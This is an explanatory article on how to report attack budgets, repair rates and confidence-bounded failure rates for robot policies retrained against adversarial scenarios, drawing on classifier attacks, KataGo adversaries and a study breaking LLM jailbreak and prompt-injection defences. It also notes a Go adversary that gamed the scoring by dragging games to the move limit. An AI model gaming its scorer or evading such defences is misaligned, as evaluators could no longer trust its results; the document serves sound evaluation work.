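# Reporting attack budgets and failure-rate bounds for adversarially retrained robot policies

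## How robot policies are attacked, retrained and tested

A robot policy is a learned controller that maps what a robot senses, and any instruction it receives, to the robot's actions. Many policies for robot arms learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and training then fits a neural network to the recorded images and movements. Other policies are made by adapting a vision-language-action model, a large network that already links images and words to robot movements, using a smaller set of recordings of the task.

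Policies of both kinds tend to work well in conditions close to those they were trained in, but can fail in conditions only slightly different. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which changes of camera viewpoint cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. To find such failures before customers do, developers search for them in simulation, train the policy further on the failures they find, and test it again. If the policy does better on the second test, they usually call it more robust. How well the results support that claim depends on the search, the test and the number of trials, and changing these can reverse the conclusion.

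### One round of the cycle

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested four policies on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket while two red balls lay on the table as distractors. A run counted as a success if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at that point was a failure. Developers need such a rule first because every later number depends on it. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy that succeeds 90% of the time with retries differs from one that succeeds 90% of the time at the first attempt.

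The developer builds a copy of the table in a simulator. A scenario is one full setting of the conditions (the positions of the three balls, the position and brightness of the lamp, and the direction of the camera), and a rollout is one run of the policy in one scenario. Simulation is attractive mainly because it takes less time and labor. Cowling needed 17 days to collect 1,340 rollouts on the real arm, whereas a simulator resets the table automatically. However, the simulator's physics and images are approximations.

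The next step is an adversarial search, in which an optimiser looks for scenarios where the policy fails. It runs the policy in a batch of scenarios, then chooses the next batch closer to the settings that produced the most failures. After a few hundred scenarios, the search may concentrate on one kind of scenario, such as a ball near the left edge of the table with the basket's shadow across it. The developer has to keep the task feasible in every scenario, because a ball beyond the arm's reach produces a failure every time and gives no information about the policy.

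A search's attack budget consists of the rollouts, computing time and restarts it may use, the size of the changes it may make, and its access to the policy. Access matters because a search that can read the network's internal values has more information than one that only observes success or failure.

Adversarial retraining then continues the policy's training on the scenarios that the search found. A recording of a failure doesn't show the right movement, so the developer needs good runs in the same scenarios. A person can demonstrate them, or the policy can learn by trial and error. The developer can also use the policy's own occasional successes in the hard scenarios. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such successes and added a tenth of the original training data to limit forgetting.

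Finally, the developer tests the retrained policy, and methods vary considerably. The easiest test is to rerun the scenarios that the earlier search found. A stricter one uses held-out scenarios, which played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the policy. The developer can also run a new search against the retrained policy, or skip the search and draw scenarios at random from a list of conditions with stated probabilities.

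### Three numbers that go by the name of robustness

These tests yield three different quantities, and papers often call each of them robustness.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a failure within a given budget, so it depends on the budget as much as on the policy. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent try, an attacker allowed K tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a policy that fails by chance in one rollout out of a hundred, this probability is 1% with one try and 98% with 392 tries.

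Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a chatbot study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. Likewise, a robot policy looks more robust when the attack searches fewer rollouts, even though the policy is unchanged.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains, for tests of language models, that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems can't show which kind a given system is. Readers of a robot policy's test results therefore need to know how often the same attack succeeds against other policies.

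The repair rate is the share of discovered failure scenarios in which the retrained policy now succeeds. Because it counts only the failures that the search found, a weak search that finds ten easy ones can lead to a perfect score. If the developer trained on those same ten scenarios, the policy may also have learned little beyond their particular layouts.

The failure rate is the probability that a rollout fails when its scenario is drawn from a stated distribution. For instance, the ball might be equally likely to lie anywhere on the table, and the lamp might be low in 2% of cases. The failure rate is the closest measure of how often a user would see the robot fail, provided the distribution resembles the user's setup. It changes with the distribution, even if the policy stays the same.

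An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose 2% of picks take place in a shadow where the original policy nearly always fails. The developer runs 100 attacks. Each attack tries 20 scenarios, with five rollouts per scenario, and succeeds if it finds one scenario in which the policy fails at least four of the five. Sixty attacks succeed, yielding one scenario each. The developer retrains on those 60 scenarios, runs 100 new attacks with the same budget, and also works out how each policy would do in 10,000 ordinary picks.

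| | Original policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 100 | 60 | 15 |
| Found failures repaired, out of 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Failures in 200 shadowed picks | 180 | 40 |
| Failures in 9,800 other picks | 196 | 490 |
| Failure rate over all 10,000 picks | 3.8% | 5.3% |

Retraining cuts attack success from 60% to 15% and repairs 80% of the failures found, but the robot drops more balls than before. Training on shadowed scenes has made its grip slightly worse in all other scenes, which account for 98% of picks. The attacks miss this because the new failures are spread thinly across those scenes. If the policy fails 5% of the time in a scenario, it will fail four out of five trials there only about three times in 100,000.

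If a single failed rollout were enough to count as a successful attack, at least 87 attacks in 100 would be expected to succeed against the original policy and more than 99 against the retrained one. The developer could therefore report a large gain or a small loss from the same two policies, depending on its definition of a successful attack, which many readers would skip.

Retraining can make a robot policy worse at ordinary tasks. In all nine retrainings by Zhao and colleagues, success on the default tasks fell. The largest drop was from 97% to 69%, in a retraining that raised success on held-out hard scenarios from 29% to 39%.

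### Seeds and restarts

All of these numbers also vary with the random seed, even when everything else stays the same. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so the same seed with the same software and settings should reproduce the run. Training, search and evaluation each have their own seed.

A training seed fixes details such as the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the noise added during training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a follow-up on the ball-picking task, compared four copies of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. In ten rollouts per copy, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. On recorded demonstrations kept out of training, the copies' errors differed by only about 1%.

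Ten rollouts is a small sample, and other policies vary less. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a simulated comparison of vision components for robots, reports success rates of 28.22%, 32.28% and 29.11% for one component under three training seeds. The four components ranked the same under each seed, but this component's success rate varied by about four points with no change in method. Retraining can vary in the same way, so a four-point gain after a single retraining could be due to chance.

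An evaluation seed covers two sources of chance, the choice of scenarios and the random noise that many current policies refine into each movement. *ActionCache* (2026), a study of faster robot policies, uses separate seeds for the task setting and the action noise. The second source is not negligible. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), repeated tests on identical simulated scenes still changed the average success rate by about 2–3%. Results vary much more on a real arm with few trials. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice in blocks of ten rollouts, the two results differed by two successes on average.

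A search seed fixes the random part of the optimiser's proposals. With one seed, the search may find the shadow at the left edge within fifty rollouts, and with another it may use its whole budget on the right-hand side of the table and find nothing.

Restarts partly remedy this. A restart begins the same search again from a different point, which helps when the optimiser has stopped making progress in one region. Zhao and colleagues, for example, restarted their search from a stored hard scenario whenever a whole batch of proposals brought no improvement. These restarts drew on a fixed budget of 3,200 rollouts. Repeating the whole search with a new seed, however, uses the full budget again. A developer who runs five such searches and reports the most damaging one has used 16,000 rollouts, so describing the attack as having "a budget of 3,200" would be misleading.

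### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the developer now draws 50 scenarios at random from the stated distribution and the retrained policy succeeds in all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but this doesn't justify believing that the true rate is zero. A short calculation gives the highest true rate that is reasonably consistent with the result.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of one success is 1 − p, and the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

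(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound. If many developers ran such tests and computed their bounds the same way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rates. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that this particular policy's true failure rate is at or below its bound.

The bound is roughly 3/n when n is fairly large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this rule, as some were reporting new keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They examined published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and found that the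 data were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

| Rollouts, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Gao and colleagues give the same figures for 20 and 50 robot trials. Fifty rollouts without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in eighteen picks. In the invented example above, the original policy would get through 50 random picks without a failure about 15% of the time, and the worse, retrained policy about 7% of the time. Fifty successes in a row are therefore poor evidence that retraining helped.

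Rare failures are harder still. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean trials are 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of one in 1,000 as at half that rate, so they barely help to tell the two apart. (When some rollouts do fail, an exact bound exists for that case as well, and it is higher.)

The formula requires independent rollouts, a condition that robot tests can easily break. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, therefore draws a new starting state and new noise for every rollout and resets the simulator each time. Fifty rollouts with the ball in the same spot under the same lamp show only how the policy performs with that ball position and lighting.

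The scenarios must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. An adversarial search chooses scenarios because they look difficult, so 50 search rollouts without a failure do not give a 5.8% bound on any failure rate. They may be better evidence than 50 random scenarios if the search is good, or worse if it got stuck, but the formula does not account for the quality of the search.

There are four main views on what a developer should report. Researchers who maintain robustness leaderboards in machine learning want the worst result an attacker can find. Those who study the statistics of robot trials prefer a failure rate over stated conditions, with a bound. Specialists in rare-event simulation try to estimate such a rate from the search for failures, by correcting for how heavily the search favoured difficult scenarios. Where robots already work in public, as autonomous vehicles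 do, developers can count the failures that occur in operation.

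## Reporting the worst result an attacker can find

The argument for reporting the worst result comes from image classification, where researchers since about 2013 have looked for tiny changes to a picture that make a neural network mislabel it. They measure a classifier by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so they run an attack and count the pictures that are still labelled correctly. This count can overstate robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those pictures. It can't understate it, because the attack has found a permitted change that causes an error on every picture left out of the count. When several attacks are run on the same classifier, the lowest accuracy is therefore the closest to the true value.

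If one search finds no failures in a robot policy and another finds forty feasible scenarios in which the arm reliably drops the ball, a report that mentions only the first search is misleading. Researchers who agree on this still disagree about which attack to use. Some want a common attack with fixed settings, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. Others want an attacker who studies each defence and looks for its particular weakness.

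### A common attack with fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard attack because researchers kept overestimating how robust their new defences were, even when they tried to follow published testing guidelines. Most relied on projected gradient descent. This attack calculates how the classifier's error would change with each pixel, moves the pixels a step in the direction that raises the error, and brings the picture back inside the permitted range if it has left it. With a fixed step size, the attack stops improving after a few iterations, so a long run may be hardly stronger than a short one. When a classifier is very confident, the computed gradient can also round to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Against one such classifier, Croce and Hein restored the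 attack by dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which does not change the classifier's decisions.

Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as robust only if all four fail. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and, at set points in the run, halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the error or if its best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best picture found so far.

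| Attack | How it searches | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, standard loss | Follows the gradient of the usual training error | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, rescaling-proof loss | Aims in turn at the nine likeliest wrong labels, with an error measure that overconfidence does not flatten | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
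| Square Attack | Tries random changes and sees only the output scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

This adds up to at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 classifiers from recent papers. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

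The component attacks can give very different results on the same defence. In runs of 100 iterations against one defence, Auto-PGD with the standard loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while Auto-PGD with the other loss reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. Similarly, if a robot developer states a budget of 3,200 rollouts but not how the search chose them, readers can't tell how strong the search was.

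*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It sets a limit for each dataset on how much an attack may change an image. In the main table for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Anyone may submit a classifier described in a public paper, and the organisers run the evaluation themselves.

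The organisers accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness, and run no optimisation while labelling a picture. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust, and no standard attack works reliably against them. The organisers exclude them to keep the table trustworthy, and acknowledge that this may bias it.

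AutoAttack can still fail on classifiers that meet the rules, so the software raises a flag when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. If an attack that uses only output scores does better than attacks with access to the whole network, the gradients are probably misleading. The idea came from a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with Square Attack causing much of the drop. Croce and colleagues then gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of a single run, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

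The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger outside attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations. The top entry for CIFAR-10 labelled 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack, and an additional attack lowered the 66.58% to 66.56%. Outside attacks lowered the accuracy of the next two entries by at most 0.06 percentage points. AutoAttack therefore came very close to the best reported attack results against leading defences that follow the rules.

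RobustBench's entry rules ban randomness, which would exclude the many robot policies that build each movement from random noise. A rollout also passes through a physics simulator, which often provides no gradients. Without them, a search over ball positions and lamps has to work from outcomes alone, as Square Attack does. A robot leaderboard would probably have to admit the kinds of system for which RobustBench found no reliable standard test.

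### An attacker who studies the defence

Developers can run a fixed attack before publishing, keep the version of their defence that scores best, and end up with a defence tailored to that attack. Adaptive attackers avoid this by studying how a defence works and designing the attack around it. Croce and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many recently published defences with new adaptive attacks. The inventors of several of those defences had already run adaptive tests themselves. An adaptive test is evidently only as good as the effort behind it, and a defence's inventors may not try as hard as others to break it.

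Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model into producing output its makers have prohibited, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using a fixed set of old attacks or a generic optimiser with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method that seemed most likely to work, choosing from gradients, reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search in which another language model proposed changes. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences.

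The closest parallel to adversarial retraining is MetaSecAlign, a language model trained on examples of prompt injections. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, while a search run against the model itself succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say earlier work on image classifiers also showed that training on attacks prepared in advance fails against new ones. The approach that has given meaningful robustness creates new attacks throughout training, and even then it protects only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

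The results also show why a report should state what the attacker knew. Against one defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% with full knowledge of it. The type of attacker also mattered. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. That comparison is uneven because hundreds of people had repeated attempts, and repetition alone raises the chance of success.

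Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break within 24 hours doesn't meet that standard, and Nasr and colleagues think nobody should call it secure.

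This is a good reason to search hard, but the report should still state how much effort the search took. A developer deciding whether to ship a robot arm would want to know whether breaking its policy took an afternoon or a month. Readers also need this information to interpret a failed attack. As Nasr and colleagues say, such experiments cannot prove a defence robust. They can only show that a serious attempt to break it failed, so the report has to describe how much effort went into that attempt.

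### Go programs retrained against known attacks

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) does report the attack budget, and it follows the cycle of attack, retraining and renewed attack more closely than any of the work above. It studies KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. In 2022 an overlapping team had trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. The adversary led KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of its games, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

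Such a fault should be easy to repair in Go, because KataGo plays far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and people who have seen the trick can easily avoid it. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By December 2023, the program no longer lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained KataGo. The adversaries could query its network on any position but couldn't read its internal values. One won 65% of games with another version of the ring. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against a version that searched less deeply before each move.

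In February 2024 the developer added positions from both these attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 program, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which won 75% of its games using a larger ring. A report covering only the two earlier adversaries would have described the repair as successful.

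The researchers also ran nine rounds of attack and retraining themselves. In each round the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary trained against the improved program. To preserve its general skill, the program played 82% of its training games against itself. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on, but lost 59% to the ninth adversary. The defence helped only when the program searched enough positions per move. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move and 4% when it searched 4,096.

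The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but ring attacks beat that program too.

| Program under attack | New adversary | Program's search per move | Adversary's wins | Attack compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, not retrained | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
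| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
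| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Two further results are directly relevant to robots. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new adversary did poorly once the program searched at least 16 positions per move, so the program looked robust. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat every earlier version. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker adversaries had got stuck in training. The nine rounds also seem to have weakened the program's ordinary play. The original KataGo, playing normally, won 66% of its games against the hardened version.

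### Attack compute as a share of training compute

The last column of the table comes from a definition that robot developers could adopt. Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that achieves a given win rate against it, divided by the compute used to train the program. The adversary may use no more compute per move than the program does. Any actual attack gives only an upper limit on this ratio, because someone may find an attack that takes less compute.

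The ratio makes both successful and failed attacks easier to interpret. Many people who could never have built the victim could run an attack that wins 91% of games using 6% of the victim's training compute. And if two robot developers each report that a new search found no failures, a search that used 25% of the policy's training compute is stronger evidence than one that used 0.1%. Rollout counts and hours don't allow that comparison between policies of very different sizes.

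The percentages depend heavily on whether they include the compute used to train earlier adversaries, though. The adversary that beat the May 2024 program took 3,671 GPU-days in total (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), against 41,511 for KataGo, which gives the 9% in the table. Most of that went into training an older adversary, which was the starting point for the new one. The new training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's total. The 467% figure for the vision transformer is high for a similar reason. That program took only 563 GPU-days to train, and its adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days from the original ring attack. Counting only the new work gives 73%.

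The choice of denominator matters just as much. The nine rounds of attack and retraining added about 6,600 GPU-days to a program that had already taken 21,681. The separate adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but 21% of the computing time spent on hardening. The gap could be far wider for a robot policy adapted from a large pretrained model, because pretraining may use far more computing time than everything the robot developer does. Developers should therefore report computing time for attack and training separately, and say what each figure includes, before giving a ratio. For searches in simulation, they should also report the number of rollouts, since the simulator may use more computing time than the policy.

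### Robot policies under fixed and adaptive attacks

Robot researchers use the words "fixed" and "adaptive" for several kinds of test. They can fix the altered scenes, so that every policy faces the same ones. They can instead fix the attack procedure and rerun it against each policy, as AutoAttack does with classifiers. Or they can redesign the procedure for each defence, as Nasr and colleagues did.

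LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 benchmark, tests policies on a fixed set of scenes. It adds changes such as different lighting and backgrounds to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Suites like this take little compute to run and allow direct comparisons between policies, but no attacker searches for scenes that make a policy fail. They resemble RobustBench's separate tables for common image corruptions, where the score is an average over corrupted images. A high score shows that a policy copes with the changes tested, but a search might still find others that make it fail. Developers can also train on the same kinds of change.

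Most defences of vision-language-action policies deal with adversarial patches, which are small images placed in the robot's view and optimised to disrupt its movements. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested such defences in quite different ways.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, asked whether retraining on some tasks can protect policies for others. They retrained policies on two groups of LIBERO tasks, extracted the resulting change in the visual network, and added it to policies for two other groups, Goal and Long. They first tested with patches made against the original policies. Then they optimised new patches against each defended policy, with a stated budget of 50,000 steps. The table gives task success with patches in both cameras' views, with each figure based on 500 rollouts.

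| Policy | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Retrained on the task itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| With the transferred change | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Both defences help a great deal even against new patches. But on the Long tasks the old patches made the retrained policy look almost twice as successful as the new ones did. They also gave it a lead of 5.8 points over the transferred defence, and this lead disappeared under the new patches. (The 2.8-point gap in the other direction could easily be chance.)

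This attacker is still modest by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, because the procedure stayed the same for every policy and the optimiser prepared the patches for the two cameras separately, although they act together. The researchers also tried a different patch attack on an older policy called OpenVLA. Retraining against the usual patches had raised OpenVLA's success under them from zero to 60.4% on the Goal tasks, but the retrained policy's success under the different attack was only 2.8%. Running the usual attack with a larger budget would not have revealed this weakness.

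Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, came closer to a tailored attack. Their defence leaves the policy unchanged. It uses the arm's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image and compares this with where the policy's visual network locates it. If the two disagree, the defence masks suspicious parts of the image. On a real arm, a patch cut success from 19 of 20 trials to 5, and the defence raised it to 16. The detector also kept working under the lighting and background changes from LIBERO-Plus.

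Wang and colleagues then designed two attacks against their own defence. One tried to keep the network's representation of the robot unchanged, and the other tried directly to keep the detector's score low. In both cases, a patch strong enough to disrupt the robot also disturbed the signal the defence monitors, and a patch that avoided this did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but the test covered one model and one group of tasks, and the main text does not give the number of optimisation steps or restarts. Both attacks were also variants of one existing method. The researchers acknowledge that an attack could change the policy's representation of an object while leaving its representation of the arm intact, and they restrict their claims to patches that work across many tasks. An adaptive attacker who does not need a patch to work across many tasks would probably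 start by targeting the representation of the object.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, report no attack on the retrained policy itself. They trained on three 50-by-50-pixel patches and tested on three others of the same size, optimised with different seeds and on different recordings. On the Long tasks, retraining raised success from 7.7% to 47.4% if the retrained policy took over shortly after the patch began to affect the robot, though each run had only 26 rollouts. Testing on new patches rules out simple memorisation of the old ones, but the new patches came from the same method and were not optimised to exploit weaknesses that the retraining introduced. When Zhang and colleagues ran the optimiser against their retrained policy on similar tasks, success fell by 41 points, so 47.4% may be well above the success rate under a renewed attack.

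The same study gives a good reason to count an attack's duration as part of the permitted change. Wu and colleagues removed the patch about two seconds after it had begun to affect the robot's movements and let the original policy continue. The policy then completed only 36.2% of the Long tasks, compared with 89.9% after random errors of the same size. A patch that is visible for two seconds is therefore a different attack from an identical patch that stays for the whole task.

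### Comparability against strength

Using the same attack on every defence gives results that others can reproduce and rank. It also prevents developers from picking an attack that suits their defence. Adaptive attacks lose much of these benefits. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures may not be comparable across defences. A low success rate may mean that the defence is good or that the attacker got tired, and computing time doesn't measure the skill of the people involved.

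Even so, the evidence favours attack strength where the two conflict. Published defences often differ by a few points, while a renewed or redesigned attack changed the results by 41 points for a robot policy, 72 for KataGo and 94 for MetaSecAlign. A precise ranking under a weak attack has little value if errors of that size are possible.

Developers can also keep most of the comparability by reporting two results, as RobustBench does for the standard attack and the strongest known attack. A robot developer can run one attack procedure, with the same budget and permitted changes, against both the original and the retrained policy to show whether retraining made that attack harder. A second team, with full knowledge of the retraining, can then try to break the new policy by any means within the permitted changes. The report should give both results and the resources each attack used.

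Results from strong searches need closer checking than those from weak ones, because strong searches also find mistakes in the scoring. One adversary trained by Tseng and colleagues learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the rules scored an unfinished board. At one point 59% of its games ended that way, until the researchers began to count such games as losses. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. In a robot simulator, an object that slips through the table because of a physics error would look like a policy failure, so someone should watch recordings of the worst cases before reporting them.

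The choice of attack also depends on who might want the robot to fail. A patch that took 50,000 optimisation steps to make won't appear on a factory wall by accident. Where strangers can put things in front of the camera, the least effort needed for a successful attack is a practical measure of security. In a closed warehouse, the robot may never meet the worst scenario, and the owner will care more about how often it drops things on an ordinary day.

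## Reporting a failure rate over a stated set of conditions

A warehouse owner who knows that an arm drops one item in 200 can estimate how many drops to expect in a day and what they will cost. Attack results can't be used to estimate that failure rate, because the attacker chose the scenarios. Researchers who study the statistics of robot trials therefore want developers to write down a scenario distribution, draw test scenarios from it at random, and report the failure rate with an upper confidence bound.

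The result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding failures, and it includes failures that attacks tend to miss. In the invented example of the shadowed table, the attacks missed a rise in the failure rate from 3.8% to 5.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with random picks, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 3,000 picks per policy.

The report should describe the distribution of conditions precisely enough for another laboratory to draw scenarios from it. "The lamp is low in 2% of picks" is usable, but "varied lighting" is too vague. The choice of conditions can matter more than anything else in the report. In one of the simulated tasks that GS and colleagues used for CORE-RL, a policy failed in 2.9% of rollouts with clean sensors and in 38.9% with random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range.

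### An exact bound when some rollouts fail

The bound for a clean run covers only the case of zero failures. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version in 1934. Suppose the policy fails in k of n independent rollouts. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of k failures or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts out of n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which it equals α, with α = 0.05 for a 95% bound. At any higher failure rate, so few failures would be less than 5% likely. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation becomes the familiar (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

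For larger k there is a shortcut. Imagine that a random number between 0 and 1 decides each rollout, which fails if its number is below p. At most k rollouts then fail exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest of the n numbers is above p. That number follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The bound is therefore the value that such a Beta variable exceeds with probability α, which is its 1 − α quantile:

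upper bound = Beta quantile(1 − α; k + 1, n − k).

Most spreadsheets have a function for this quantile.

| Failures | Observed rate in 50 rollouts | 95% upper bound | Observed rate in 3,000 rollouts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.8% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 2% | 9.1% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 4% | 12.1% | 0.07% | 0.21% |

With 50 rollouts, one dropped ball raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than three percentage points. The developer may then be strongly tempted to decide that the camera was loose and the rollout shouldn't count, so the developer should decide before the test what would justify excluding a rollout.

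The 95% guarantee holds for any n and any true failure rate, as it does after a clean run. The common textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, has no such guarantee, and after a clean run its width is zero. GS and colleagues reject it for safety claims because it is least reliable when the failure rate is near zero or one.

Under their reliability certificate, the buyer sets a maximum acceptable failure rate, 5% in their experiments, and accepts the policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher. A rollout counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. If only safety violations counted, a policy could score perfectly by ending every episode immediately.

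One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of 10,000 rollouts but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence that the bounds for all nine noise settings held at once, so they gave each setting a ninth of the 10% error allowance. If they had tested only this setting, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. Readers therefore need to know how many bounds a developer computed, including any that the report leaves out.

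A policy whose failure rate is close to the limit needs many rollouts to certify. At 90% confidence, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes 45 rollouts if none fails, 306 if ten fail, and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

GS and colleagues also issued certificates for noise they call adversarial. Such a certificate bounds the failure rate only under the perturbations they applied.

### Repeated rollouts in one scenario

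The derivation above assumes that rollouts are independent. Suppose a developer runs ten rollouts in each of 300 scenarios and reports 3,000 trials. A hard scenario makes all ten of its rollouts more likely to fail, so the later ones add less information than the first.

Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and let v be the variance of one outcome. Let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts in the same scenario. The total for m rollouts in one scenario then has variance

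mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent rollouts would give mv. Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of rollouts by it gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate equally well. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 3,000 rollouts estimate the failure rate as well as about 545 independent trials would.

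If all 3,000 rollouts succeed, treating them as independent gives a failure-rate bound of 0.10%, while treating them as 545 trials gives 0.55%. The 0.55% figure is still only approximate, and ρ can't be estimated from a test without failures. Without an assumption about ρ, the developer can claim only the 1.0% bound for 300 trials, because the policy might do the same thing every time it meets a given scenario.

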